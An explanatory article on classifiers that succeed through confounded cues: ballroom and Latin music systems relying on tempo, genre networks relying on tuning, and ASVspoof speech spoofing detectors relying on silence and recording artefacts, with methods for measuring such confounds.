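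In a test of whether the filters were harmless, 152 people listened to 32 excerpts, half of them filtered. They were right about the singing in about 98% of cases, with no significant difference between filtered and original excerpts.

They also checked that the filtered recordings were statistically similar to the training data, since a mismatch would have made the test unfair. They trained simple classifiers to tell training recordings from test recordings and used the results to estimate how far the two sets diverged. The estimates ranged from 0.24 to 0.40 for unfiltered test recordings and from 0.26 to 0.39 for filtered ones, which they considered about the same. This check is less convincing than the listening test. On the third collection, the estimate was 0.39 after deflation, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 in two trials without filtering, and simple classifiers could easily miss differences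 that affect a more complex system.

The researchers did not identify the cue the systems used, but they think the systems probably learned some uncontrolled property that correlated with singing in these collections and was disturbed by the filters.

### Tempo in ballroom music

Sturm had more success finding the cue when he studied dance music. In *The "Horse" Inside*, he examined the method that won the 2013 MIREX contest for classifying Latin music, with an accuracy of 77.6%. The contest's data are not public, so he trained the system on BALLROOM, a collection of 698 half-minute excerpts from a website about ballroom dancing. He used seven labels: cha cha, jive, quickstep, rumba, samba, tango and waltz. The collection's creators wanted systems to learn the characteristic rhythmic patterns of each dance. The system correctly labelled 190 of the 206 test excerpts, or 92%.

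The system compares each ten-second stretch of music with copies of itself delayed by up to four seconds. A steady beat produces a peak wherever the delay matches the time between repeated sounds. A deep neural network then labels each stretch with a dance, and the excerpt gets the most common label. Sturm worked out from the design that the comparison discards nearly all information about pitch and instruments. The system therefore couldn't have been identifying tangos by the sound of the bandoneon, for example, although in BALLROOM this instrument occurs only in tangos.

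Sturm then changed the pitch of the test excerpts without changing the tempo, and the tempo without changing the pitch, in steps of 1%. Changing the pitch by up to 16% had little effect on the system's score, but changing the tempo by at most 6% was enough either to make the score perfect or to lower it to the level of random guessing. A 5% change makes a 30-second recording only a second and a half longer or shorter. The system misclassified twelve cha cha excerpts after an average tempo increase of just 3.7 beats per minute, labelling most of them as tango.

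Tempo predicts the label because dancers need music at a suitable speed. The World Sport Dance Federation sets tempo ranges for competitions, including 120–128 beats per minute for cha cha, 124–132 for tango, 168–176 for jive and 200–208 for quickstep. Some recordings in BALLROOM fall outside these ranges, but each dance clusters around a typical tempo. Sturm built a classifier that used only tempo and copied the label of the training excerpt with the closest one. It did far better than guessing but confused some dances. When he halved or doubled the tempos of certain dances, as if tapping a foot on every second beat or twice per beat, it scored about as well as the neural network. The adjusted version could not label new recordings, because the adjustment depends on already knowing the dance, but it shows that tempo separates the seven dances well when these differences in counting beats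 are corrected.

Sturm also tested the network on 200 recordings he made of a repeated burst of noise, at rates from 50 to 260 bursts per minute. The network confidently assigned dances to many of them, and the rates it associated with a dance often matched that dance's tempo in the training data, or half or double it. He then accented every second, third or fourth burst. A waltz has three beats in a bar, so a system that recognised waltz rhythm should have preferred "waltz" when every third burst was louder. The network showed no such clear preference.

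If the network's label depended only on tempo, Sturm should have been able to get any label by changing a recording's speed. He found no tempo at which all the test excerpts received the same label, but narrow ranges worked for particular dances. The network labelled every cha cha excerpt as rumba at 95–96.5 beats per minute, as tango at 129–130.5, as waltz at about 140–144 and as samba at 144.5–147.5. Similarly, in his last experiment, Pfungst got wrong answers from Hans by making the movements deliberately. The lack of a single tempo that worked for all the excerpts suggests that the network also used something besides tempo, and Sturm cautiously describes the cue as "highly related to" the link between tempo and label.

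Finally, he generated 6,020 random drum patterns with four beats to the bar, using jive instruments and a jive tempo. The network gave its maximum confidence to 447 of them, labelling 128 as jive, 122 as waltz, 79 as tango and the rest as other dances. A listener would hardly hear a waltz in music with four beats to the bar. Tempo could explain the mistake, since the official range for the Viennese waltz, 174–180 beats per minute, overlaps with that for jive, and the range for the ordinary waltz, 84–90, is about half the speed of jive.

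Some researchers consider tempo a good cue for dance style, but the collection's creators set a different task, which was to recognise rhythmic patterns.

### Latin music

The 2013 contest used the Latin Music Dataset, which is 4.5 times as large as BALLROOM. In *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen (2015) rebuilt the winning system with this dataset and changed the tempo of the test recordings. As with BALLROOM, tempo changes of at most 6% could greatly raise or lower the score.

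Unlike BALLROOM, the Latin collection doesn't seem to have a strong link between tempo and label, so the system's sensitivity to tempo is harder to explain. Sturm and colleagues concluded that the system used some low-level property that depends on time in seconds rather than beats. Slowing a song by 5% makes every interval in it 5% longer, so such a property would change even if tempo itself were a poor guide to genre. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm wrote that he could not say what this cue was. He argued that nobody had yet shown that the system recognised genre, so the burden of proof lay with those who claimed it did.

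### Tuning

Most musicians tune the A above middle C to 440 Hz, but some recordings are slightly higher or lower. Listeners don't use this difference to tell pop from jazz. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification* (2019), Qin and Lerch tested whether a neural network uses tuning to classify genre. They adapted a network that others had trained to tag music and used it to classify clips from GTZAN and from FMA-small, which has 8,000 clips in eight genres. Then they shifted the pitch of the test clips by up to five semitones in either direction, in steps of about a sixth to a quarter of a semitone.

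Without any pitch shift, accuracy was 88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on FMA-small. Accuracy fell overall as the shift grew, but it peaked at or near every whole semitone and dipped in between, with swings of up to about 10%. A song was therefore more likely to be mislabeled when shifted by half a semitone than by a full semitone.

This is probably because a shift of one semitone moves each note to another standard frequency, while a shift of half a semitone moves it between standard frequencies. Synthesizers usually default to 440 Hz tuning, and acoustic instruments vary more. Consistent with this, the pattern was strong for pop and almost absent for jazz.

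Qin and Lerch then trained the network on clips shifted by the same range of amounts, including fractions of a semitone, and the peaks and dips disappeared. They warned that researchers who vary the pitch of their training data usually shift it by whole semitones, which would leave the problem in place.

They call tuning a confounding variable, but their experiment shows only that the network's output depended on tuning. For tuning to have raised the network's score, it would also have to predict genre, and the experiment does not show that it did in either collection. The network may have had too little training data at unusual tunings to handle them well. They also split both collections at random, without an artist filter, so an odd tuning could have helped to identify an artist or album. Measuring the tuning of every clip and trying to predict its genre from that alone, as Sturm did with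 tempo, would help to settle the question.

### Brittle systems and horses

The main objection to these tests is that a system may fail on altered recordings without being a horse. Researchers in image recognition had found that neural networks misclassify "adversarial examples", inputs with tiny changes designed to cause an error. The autotagging study cites Szegedy and colleagues, who could find a nearly identical but misclassified version of every test image their networks classified correctly. If this is true of good systems as well as bad ones, a system's score may fall under deflation only because the system is brittle.

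Music classifiers have the same weakness. In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) built an adversary that used a network's own parameters to find the smallest change that would produce a confident error. This is harder with sound than with pictures, because their networks took slices of a spectrogram as input, and an arbitrary change to a spectrogram may not correspond to any possible recording. They therefore had to take care to produce valid audio. The adversary was very effective against two kinds of network on two collections. Networks that analysed the spectrogram with convolutions, small filters that slide across it, were harder to fool than networks that classified each slice separately and took a majority vote. Including the adversary's examples in the training data did not make new networks any more resistant.

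Deflation uses random filters instead of a network's parameters, but it also searches for failures, and a search can make a small weakness look large. Suppose a system is right about 85% of the recordings, and that any one filter has a 5% chance of changing a correct answer. After ten rounds of deflation, in which every recording that is still correct gets a new filter, the expected score is

0.85 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.51.

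Deflation searches for filters that make a system's correct answers wrong, and inflation searches for filters that make its wrong answers correct. If each filter had a 5% chance of changing an answer, ten rounds of deflation would lower a score of 85% to about 51%, which is roughly chance for two equally large classes. Ten rounds of inflation would raise it to about 91%. Yet the system would give the same answer to 95% of recordings after a single random filter. Real recordings differ in how easily a filter changes the answer, so the actual scores would follow a different curve, but they would still depend on the number of rounds. A study that uses deflation should therefore also report how the score changes when every recording gets one random filter and nobody selects the results.

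The autotagging researchers anticipated part of this objection. They distinguish their method from robustness testing, which makes conditions progressively harder and expects the score to fall. Their filters don't make singing any harder for people to hear, and the scores rise as easily as they fall. They also say they are testing the evaluation, not predicting real-world performance. This is a good answer to the charge that the filters are unfair, but it doesn't show that the systems got their original scores from a confounded cue. A system that mostly recognises singing but makes erratic mistakes could also have its score pushed in both directions.

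Sturm and Flexer wrote in 2023 that adversarial attacks can reveal what a system relies on. This works only if the change is specific enough to point to a particular property. A random filter alters dozens of frequency bands at once, while stretching a recording alters its timing and little else. The BALLROOM study therefore makes a much better case than the singing study. In the BALLROOM study, one kind of change had a large effect and another had almost none, which we would not expect if the system were brittle in general. The wrong answers also shifted predictably towards dances with the new tempo. A separate analysis showed that tempo predicted the label in the collection, so the score could have come from tempo.

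Besides searching for the smallest change that would cause an error, Sturm stretched all 206 test excerpts by 32 different amounts within 15% and counted all the results. The network still labelled about 66% of the waltz recordings as waltz, but it got more than half the answers wrong for every other dance.

The evidence on the other collections is less complete. Tempo had a large effect on the Latin system, but apparently didn't predict the labels well. The semitone pattern in Qin and Lerch's results is too regular to come from general brittleness, but evidence linking tuning to genre is missing. Their remedy worked, whereas training on adversarial examples had not helped Kereliuk and colleagues. This may be because tuning is a single property whose full range training data can cover, while an adversary can look for a new weakness each time.

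A random search can still help researchers decide where to look. Rodriguez Algarra's doctoral thesis on the scattering systems combined deflation with the targeted interventions that led to the discovery of the inaudible sound in GTZAN.

### Would a second collection be enough?

Thibault Langlois, who co-wrote the singing study, had a different objection. In his reply to Sturm, he suggested a separate test collection because he thought the problem lay mostly with the datasets. He wrote that anyone who trained a genre classifier on a small collection such as ISMIR2004 would find it very hard not to make a horse, and that a much larger and more difficult collection might have prevented the discussion.

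Sturm largely agrees about the cause. He wrote that the BALLROOM network had learned its cue from its training data "through no fault of its own". Testing on a second collection can also expose a problem. The autotagging study cites Marques and colleagues (2011), who found that leading systems trained on one collection typically fail on collections from other sources.

However, a drop in accuracy on a second collection doesn't identify the cue a system relies on. The drop could also come from differences in recording quality, kinds of music or what counts as "rock". Altering a recording avoids these complications because everything else about it stays the same.

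Testing on a second collection would also be unlikely to expose a world-induced cue. Other ballroom recordings would probably follow the same competition tempos, and the semitone pattern appeared in both of Qin and Lerch's collections. A larger collection is not a safeguard by itself, since the system trained on the much larger Latin collection was as sensitive to small tempo changes as the one trained on BALLROOM.

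## Why could speech spoofing detectors succeed by timing silence?

Speaker verification systems check a person's identity by voice. They were designed to reject impostors who speak in their own voices, and they do much worse against imitations of the right voice. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes a test in which artificial speech raised a leading system's equal error rate (EER) from 2.30% to 36.00% for male speakers and from 2.08% to 39.53% for female speakers. A spoofing detector is a separate program that decides whether a recording is bona fide speech, meaning that a person spoke it into the microphone, or spoofed speech. It doesn't need to know who is speaking or what they said.

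Researchers mostly train and compare these detectors on data from the ASVspoof challenges. The first, in 2015, covered text-to-speech, in which software generates a voice from written text, and voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. The 2017 challenge covered replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of the victim to the microphone. The 2019 challenge had a "logical access" part for artificial speech and a "physical access" part for replay.

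The organisers publish labelled recordings for training and development, then test the detectors on an evaluation set that contains many unfamiliar attacks. *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing* (2018) counts 49 systems submitted in 2017. The organisers ranked them by EER. According to *t-DCF* (2018), a paper on measuring spoofing detection, the 2017 evaluation set had 1,298 genuine recordings and 12,008 replayed ones.

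### Clicks and blank openings in the 2017 data

To make the replayed recordings, the organisers joined genuine recordings with a keypad tone between them. They played the result through a loudspeaker, recorded it again and cut the new recording at the tones. Genuine and replayed speech therefore went through different editing.

In *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Chettri and Sturm reported that genuine recordings in the collection began with a stretch of exact zeros, which the replayed ones lacked, and that the detectors they studied used this difference. The organisers then released a corrected version of the data. In *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020) looked at the waveforms in the corrected version and listened to the recordings. About 60% of the genuine training recordings had noise, music or silence in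 the first 300 milliseconds, while 69% of the replayed ones had speech there. They also found three more specific differences in how recordings began.

| Found at the start of the recording | Genuine, training | Replayed, training | Genuine, development | Replayed, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt click | 36.4% | 2.5% | 23.6% | 0% |
| More than 10 milliseconds of exact zeros | 19.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
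| Keypad tone | 0% | 45.6% | 0% | 16.6% |

Chettri and colleagues trained two neural networks and three simpler statistical classifiers on the unaltered data, then removed parts of the test recordings without retraining. In one test, they cut the first 100 milliseconds from correctly classified genuine recordings that began with a click. The larger network then reclassified 23% of these recordings in the evaluation set as spoofed, and the other detectors reclassified 7% to 12%.

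Removing the keypad tone changed the detectors' answers for at most 2.2% of the affected development recordings, even though the tone occurred in nearly half of the replayed training recordings and in none of the genuine ones. Chettri and colleagues suggest that the tone added little because replay leaves so many other traces in the sound. The ticking clock in the dog recordings that Bolaños and colleagues used was also a cue that had little effect.

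They also removed everything before and after the speech. This had the largest effect.

| Detector | EER on whole recordings | Genuine recordings rejected after trimming the test audio | EER after retraining on trimmed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | 10.7% | 50.7% | 14.6% |
| Smaller neural network | 13.4% | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| Cosine distance | 14.8% | 42.0% | 18.9% |
| Support vector machine | 15.6% | 42.6% | 19.3% |
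| Gaussian mixture model | 13.7% | 46.8% | 18.3% |

The first two columns of figures are comparable because the equal error rate (EER) is the share of genuine recordings a detector rejects when its threshold is set at that point. After trimming, the larger network rejected half of the genuine recordings, up from about one in ten. Part of this increase is a general shift in the scores. Chettri and colleagues kept the original thresholds, and on the development set the detectors also accepted fewer replayed recordings after trimming. Both changes fit a detector that treats a blank opening as a sign of genuine speech.

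The last column shows that the detectors could do most of the task without the cue, since their EERs after retraining were only 1.4 to 4.6 points higher than before. The 2016 study of inaudible sound in GTZAN did not include this retraining. The EER of a sixth detector, a network that judged each short frame separately, fell from 28.95% to 15.94% with trimming.

More than 60 papers had used the 2017 data by then, and Chettri and colleagues wrote that none had asked why the detectors appeared to work. A 2018 paper reported an EER of 0% on the original version of the data, although researchers already knew about its silence problem.

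### The length of the silence in ASVspoof 2019

The logical access part of ASVspoof 2019 became the most widely used test for detectors of artificial speech. While training detectors on it, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues noticed that the genuine recordings had much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the spoofed ones (*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, 2021). They attribute this to developers usually trimming silence from the recordings used to train text-to-speech systems, because silences of arbitrary length make training harder. The systems therefore produce speech with no silence at either end.

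To test how well the length of the leading silence predicts whether a recording is spoofed, Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network on that length alone, in seconds. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.12% on the evaluation set, where guessing would give 50%. The EER was higher on the development set, at 31.09%, because the evaluation set contains more attacks with very short silences.

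They also give the result as an accuracy of up to 85%, which is less informative because always answering "spoofed" would be right about 90% of the time. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, count 63,882 spoofed recordings among the 71,237 in the evaluation set.

Müller and colleagues then trained three established types of detector with and without the silence. In a further version, the detectors received a random 2.4-second slice of each recording, so they could not consistently find the beginning or end. The table gives the EERs in percent, averaged over two runs.

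| Detector | Development, whole | Development, trimmed | Evaluation, whole | Evaluation, trimmed | Evaluation, random slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 7.08 | 8.83 | 5.87 | 27.23 | 24.68 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 0.15 | 0.68 | 7.48 | 26.27 | 20.02 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.84 | 6.21 | 8.33 | 27.28 | 19.05 |

Without reliable access to the silence, none of these detectors did as well on the evaluation set as the network that was given only the length of the silence. The random slices also left out some speech, so slicing is weaker evidence than trimming.

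The development set uses the same six attack algorithms as the training set, and the second detector in the table had an EER of only 0.68% there with trimmed audio. It could recognise fakes from these six algorithms by their speech, but this helped little against the 11 new algorithms in the evaluation set. Timing silence also worked on new attacks because most text-to-speech systems leave silence out. Good performance on unfamiliar attacks is usually evidence that a detector has learned something general, and here that was probably the missing silence.

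Trimming only the test audio raised the EER of an LSTM trained on whole recordings from 7.35% to 35.32%. Müller and colleagues also tested RawNet2, a network that works directly on the waveform and was an official baseline for the 2021 challenge. Its EER on the 2019 evaluation set rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when they trimmed the silence. Elabid and Arar point out that the description doesn't make clear whether this trimming included the test recordings.

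Two results suggest that the detectors were measuring the silence themselves. Adding its length as an extra input to detectors that already had the whole recording did not improve their scores, presumably because they could already infer it from the audio. The 2021 data also seem to have had the problem. In the preliminary phase of the 2021 challenge, the network that used only the leading silence scored 19.93% and 17.42% on the two artificial speech tasks.

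### How much silence there is, and what it contains

A recording with its silence removed differs from the original in two ways, since it lacks both the pauses themselves and whatever faint sound they contained. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, tried to separate the two. They divided each recording into frames of 10 milliseconds, used voice activity detection to mark the frames without speech, and calculated the proportion of silence as

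P = *N*ₛ / *N*ₜ,

where *N*ₛ is the number of silent frames and *N*ₜ the total number of frames. Unlike the length of the leading silence, this includes pauses in the middle of a sentence and doesn't depend on how long the recording is.

The proportion of silence averaged about 0.4 in genuine speech. It was about the same for voice conversion but much lower for most text-to-speech systems. This is because voice conversion starts from a recording of a real person and keeps that person's pauses, whereas text-to-speech software starts from written text, which contains no breaths and few hints about pauses.

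Zhang and colleagues used the proportion by itself as a detector. On the ten text-to-speech attacks in the 2019 evaluation set (A07 to A16), the EER ranged from 0.20% to 7.89%. On the three voice conversion attacks (A17 to A19), it was between 46% and 48%, close to guessing. The overall EER of 18.2% combines good detection of text-to-speech with almost no detection of voice conversion.

They then tested three detectors. SENet works on spectrograms, LCNN on a compact description of the spectrum and AASIST on the raw waveform. The researchers removed all the silence the software could find, including pauses inside sentences, instead of only trimming the ends. The table gives EERs in percent for the whole evaluation set and for two of its attacks, a text-to-speech system (A10) and a voice conversion system (A17).

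| Detector and attack | Whole recordings | Silence removed from test only | Silence removed from training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet, all attacks | 1.14 | 25.5 | 20.1 |
| SENet, A10 | 0.37 | 44.1 | 35.0 |
| SENet, A17 | 2.50 | 7.55 | 2.97 |
| LCNN, all attacks | 6.76 | 28.7 | 26.4 |
| LCNN, A10 | 0.55 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| LCNN, A17 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 7.83 |
| AASIST, all attacks | 1.59 | 23.8 | 21.0 |
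| AASIST, A10 | 1.24 | 51.3 | 45.6 |
| AASIST, A17 | 1.69 | 5.49 | 1.87 |

Retraining did little to help with A10, which uses Tacotron 2 to produce high-quality speech. Without the silence, the detectors were often close to guessing. On A17, SENet and AASIST recovered almost completely after retraining, and LCNN did better without the silence than with it. AASIST retrained without silence had an EER of only 0.10% on A09, another text-to-speech system, so the speech itself can be enough to detect a system.

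Removing frames also joins pieces of speech that were not next to each other, and these unnatural joins may have harmed the detectors. A second set of experiments therefore masked frames instead of deleting them. With the speech masked, a detector could use only the length, position and sound of the silence. SENet reached an EER of 6.24% on these recordings, slightly better than LCNN's 6.76% on the full ones. With the silence masked, a detector could still use the length and position of the pauses, but not the sound in them. SENet's overall EER rose from 1.14% to 3.44%, and most of the loss was on voice conversion. Its EER rose from 1.48% to 9.60% for A19, but only from 0.37% to 0.81% for A10.

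The sound of a pause can reveal voice conversion because a real pause includes breathing, lip movements and background noise, which voice conversion systems change when they regenerate the recording. Unusually, the A19 system converts only the speech frames and copies the rest, but Zhang and colleagues still saw small irregularities in its pauses, including some that looked like brief impulses of noise.

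They also propose masking the silence as a remedy, since detectors may learn quirks of the pauses in their training data. Masking cut SENet's EER from 45.09% to 13.15% when they trained it on the 2019 data and tested it on the 2015 evaluation set, but LCNN improved by less than a point and AASIST not at all. On the 2021 task with compressed audio and more than 100 spoofing algorithms, all three improved by between 0.8 and 2.1 points. Masking doesn't change the length of the silence, and text-to-speech systems in the 2015 data also produce too little of it. A better score on the 2015 data therefore doesn't show that the detector has stopped relying on the length of the silence.

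### The hidden part of the 2021 challenge

The organisers of the 2021 challenge used voice activity detection to remove the non-speech parts from hidden subsets of the evaluation data. According to Elabid and Arar's summary of the challenge overview, the top-ranked systems did worse on these subsets, and the drop was larger for text-to-speech than for voice conversion. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results on the 2019 data and extends them to the best detectors that other teams had built for a competition.

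The 2021 results also suggest that the silence problem was not limited to the simpler research models. The three detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested had EERs between 6.9% and 8.7% on the 2021 logical access task, where the recordings had passed through telephone systems. When the researchers removed the silence and retrained the detectors, the EERs rose to between 27.7% and 33.0%.

### Silence in a large pretrained model

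Many recent detectors start from a large network already trained on many hours of unlabelled speech. Elabid and Arar studied one such network, WavLM Base, which was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. Its 12 successive layers each produce a different representation of the recording. To find which layers hold information about spoofing, researchers often train a small classifier on each one and rank the layers by error rate. If some layers represent silence better than others, the ranking may partly reflect that.

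Elabid and Arar left WavLM unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of one layer, so a difference between two results had to come from the layer or the data. They trained on the 2019 data with and without the silence at the ends of each recording, and tested each classifier on both kinds of recording. To remove the silence, they trimmed frames at either end that were more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest frame. They repeated each training run five times.

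A second test collection, In-the-Wild, consists of 31,779 genuine and fake recordings of public figures. Its fake recordings have the longer leading silence, with a median of 0.24 seconds compared with zero for the genuine ones. In the 2019 evaluation set, the medians are 0.05 seconds for fake recordings and 0.77 seconds for genuine ones. The genuine In-the-Wild clips probably begin abruptly because they were cut from longer recordings. A simple classifier trained on silence measurements from the 2019 data had an EER of 18.8% or 23.4% on the 2019 evaluation set, depending on the threshold for silence, but between 49% and 58% on In-the-Wild.

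The table shows the EERs in percent for a classifier that uses the mean and standard deviation of layer 4's output over time.

| Trained on | Tested on | ASVspoof 2019 evaluation | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recordings | Whole recordings | 1.48 | 18.26 |
| Whole recordings | Trimmed recordings | 7.75 | 17.63 |
| Trimmed recordings | Whole recordings | 5.37 | 16.93 |
| Trimmed recordings | Trimmed recordings | 5.99 | 15.08 |

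On the 2019 data, trimming the test recordings raised the EER by 6.3 points. Retraining on trimmed audio recovered only 1.8 of those points, so about 4.5 points of the original performance seem to have depended on the silence. The retrained classifier scored about the same whether or not the test recordings had silence. The other layers showed a similar pattern. Trimming only the test audio raised the EER of classifiers trained on whole recordings by 6.3 to 19.9 points, a statistically significant increase for every layer.

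Silence explains little of the gap between 1.48% and 18.26%, and most of it must come from something else about the recordings or the spoofing methods. The fakes in In-the-Wild have more silence than the genuine speech, so a classifier that took long silence as a sign of genuine speech should do badly there and improve once the silence is trimmed. But trimming the test audio changed the error of classifiers trained on whole recordings by at most 1.11 points at any layer. Trimming both training and test audio helped at most layers, although the 3.2-point improvement at layer 4 could be chance, since the collection has only 54 speakers in each class.

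Trimming also changed the ranking of the layers. Layer 5 was best on the 2019 evaluation set both times, with an EER of 1.37% before trimming and 5.03% after, but layer 1 dropped from sixth place to last as its EER rose from 3.15% to 15.97%. Elabid and Arar measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which compares the layers in pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

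τ is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the 2019 data it was 0.58, so roughly 52 of the 66 pairs kept their order. With a stricter trimming threshold of 15 decibels, τ fell to about 0.4 and layer 6 became the best.

It is difficult to choose a trimming threshold that removes the silence cue without also removing part of the voice. After trimming at 40 decibels, a classifier that used only measurements of the remaining silence still had an EER of about 33% to 36%, because the rule stops cutting at the first brief sound and leaves any pause after it. At 15 decibels, the rule removed a median of 54% of the length of genuine evaluation recordings, possibly including breaths and quiet speech.

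Even so, the pretrained model lost much less performance than the earlier detectors. Its best layer still had an EER of 6.20% or lower at all three thresholds tested, compared with more than 25% for the trimmed detectors that Müller and colleagues trained from scratch. This suggests that its features contain much useful information besides the silence at the ends. However, Elabid and Arar did not remove pauses within sentences, and those pauses are part of the difference that Zhang and colleagues measured.

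The results for individual attacks agree with the earlier studies. Trimming at 40 decibels increased the EER for A10 by 16.7 to 24.3 points, depending on the layer and how the researchers summarised it. The EER for A17, a voice conversion attack, fell by about a point.

### Whether detectors should use silence

Müller and colleagues object to the large difference in the length of the silences. A detector that has learned this difference can tell how a recording was edited without having learned anything about the voice. They consider the sound of a silence a legitimate cue, because a real silence contains faint noise from the room and the microphone, which a text-to-speech system is unlikely to reproduce perfectly.

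Some text-to-speech systems do produce too little silence, but that does not make silence a reliable sign of fake speech. Zhang and colleagues found too little silence in three systems in the 2015 data and in one of two systems in another collection of fake speech. The second system, another version of Tacotron 2, produced about as much silence as real speakers. Editing a recording also changes the length of its silence, as In-the-Wild shows. A detector that relies on something outside the voice is also easier for an attacker to fool.

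Müller and colleagues suggested either publishing a version of the data without the silence or adding recordings until both classes had silences of similar length. Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) trim the silence before training a detector that uses four layers of XLS-R, a larger pretrained speech model, according to Elabid and Arar. Its EER on In-the-Wild is 4.94%, much lower than the 16% to 21% of the WavLM classifiers that Elabid and Arar selected on their development set. But it also uses a different model and more varied training data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from trimming. Zhang and colleagues used one model for the silence and another for the speech below 1 kHz, then averaged their scores. The results varied between detectors and collections.

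It is not yet clear whether ASVspoof 5, a newer collection, still has the cue. Elabid and Arar trained only on the 2019 data. They cite two other studies of WavLM Base that trained on ASVspoof 5. One found that layer 4 was best and the other found that layer 11 was, but neither compared its layers with and without silence.

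## How large is a cue's effect, and how is it measured?

Researchers can measure a cue's effect by removing the cue or by planting one. To remove a cue, they change the data split or the recordings so that the cue no longer predicts the label, then check how far the score falls. To plant one, they add a property, such as background noise, to the recordings of one class and check how closely a classifier's predictions track it. The experiments on inaudible sound in GTZAN and on silence in ASVspoof removed cues.

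### Giving one system two tests

An artist filter changes the training recordings as well as the test recordings. In the 2016 study of GTZAN, no trained system was tested on both the random and the artist-filtered test sets, so part of the fall in scores may have come from different training music or harder test recordings. An artist filter also limits how often researchers can repeat an experiment, since they can't divide a genre with nine artists into more than nine parts without splitting one artist's recordings between parts.

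Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, proposed a procedure that avoids both problems. They call a test set "regulated" if it follows a rule that breaks the link between the cue and the label, and "unregulated" if it doesn't. Each trained system takes both tests, so a difference between its two scores can't come from its training. The procedure has six steps:

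1. List the suspected cues, drawing on analyses of the collection, published systems and knowledge of the field.
2. Choose an intervention for each cue. Changing the data split suits properties such as artist, album or recording device, but requires knowing the value for every recording. Changing the sound doesn't require this, but it does require an alteration that leaves the label true.
3. Draw many training sets and make an ordinary test set and its regulated versions for each. Two suspected cues require four test sets, one for each combination.
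4. Choose a wide range of methods, including some that are likely to do badly.
5. Train every method on every training set and score it on all the matching test sets.
6. Work out how the regulated scores relate to the unregulated ones.

In step 3, it is hard to get enough test recordings by artists who are not in the training set. The usual "bootstrap" method would draw 100 times from a genre's 100 excerpts, returning each excerpt before the next draw. Some excerpts would be drawn more than once, so the training set would contain about 63 different ones. The remaining 37 or so would form the unregulated test set. Removing every excerpt whose artist is also in the training set would give the regulated test set, but blues has only nine artists, so almost nothing would be left.

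Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues therefore wrote the "regulated bootstrap", an algorithm that checks whether at least ten excerpts per genre would remain outside the training set. If a genre falls short, the algorithm picks artists at random and sets aside all their excerpts until it has ten, then draws the training set from the others. Blues needed this correction in 99.99% of 100,000 simulated draws, and disco, which has the most artists, in only 0.11%.

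For step 6, they suggest starting with a straight line:

regulated score = α × unregulated score + κ.

If α is close to 1 and κ is clearly different from 0, the cue adds about the same number of points to every score. If κ is close to 0 and α is below 1, the cue inflates every score by about the same proportion.

### Artists and inaudible sound, measured again

The researchers applied the procedure to GTZAN with 12 sets of features, eight learning algorithms and 40 training sets, which gave 3,840 trained systems. They left the algorithms at their default settings to get scores ranging from poor to good, so the scores are not a fair guide to how well any method could do.

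Removing the shared artists from the test sets lowered mean recall by 8.5 points on average. It also made the test sets smaller, so the researchers checked whether size alone could explain the drop. When they removed the same number of excerpts at random, the smaller test set gave an equal or higher score 53.7% of the time, compared with 12.8% when they removed excerpts by artist.

The fitted line had α = 0.712 and κ = 0.034, with recall on a scale from 0 to 1. A system with an unregulated score of 0.80 would be expected to score 0.60 on unfamiliar artists, and one with 0.30 would be expected to score 0.25. The line leaves a score of about 0.12 unchanged, which is close to the 0.10 expected from guessing. Repeated artists seem to inflate a system's advantage over guessing by about 40%, and to add nothing when a system has no advantage. The line fits well overall (R² = 0.929) but less well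 for the highest scores, which are the ones researchers publish.

The effect also varied widely between genres. Recall for blues fell by 19 points, more than half its value, while recall for metal and classical fell by only about 8% in relative terms. Metal and classical each have fewer than half as many artists as disco, so the researchers suggest that these two genres are so unlike the others that a system can recognise them without knowing the artist.

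Shared artists mostly did not change which methods looked best, as Kendall's τ between the regulated and unregulated rankings was 0.91. This is more reassuring than Flexer's comparison of three methods, where the artist filter erased the best method's advantage.

The researchers then tested the same trained systems on the test recordings with the sound below 20 Hz filtered out. Average recall fell by 9.8 points, about the same as for artists, but the loss depended heavily on the features. Systems with scattering features, which include frequency bands below 20 Hz, lost between 41% and 57% of their recall on average. With any other feature set, the average loss was at most 4%. Many scattering systems went from among the best on the original recordings to among the worst on the filtered ones. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.52.

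Filtering lowered the systems' scores by 28 points on average, even on the recordings they had been trained on. The systems had therefore used the inaudible sound, or something related to it such as overall energy, to recognise those recordings.

Hip hop lost the least recall under the filter, 5.5%, while jazz lost 37.2%. This weakens one possible defence of these systems, that very low frequencies are a real feature of some genres, such as the sub-bass drums in hip hop.

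The procedure does not show how well a system would do if trained without the cue, because every system learned from unregulated recordings. The researchers left that test for future work. Retraining can make a large difference, since the replay detectors of Chettri and colleagues recovered most of their performance after it.

### When two cues overlap

With two suspected cues, a researcher can also ask whether they carry the same information. Let *y* be a system's score on the ordinary test set, *y*₁ its score with the first cue regulated, *y*₂ its score with the second regulated, and *y*₁₂ its score with both regulated. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues define the accumulated variation as the sum of the two separate drops,

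Δ_A = (*y* − *y*₁) + (*y* − *y*₂),

and the real variation as the drop when both cues are regulated at once,

Δ_R = *y* − *y*₁₂.

If Δ_R is smaller than Δ_A, the two effects overlap. If it is larger, they reinforce each other.

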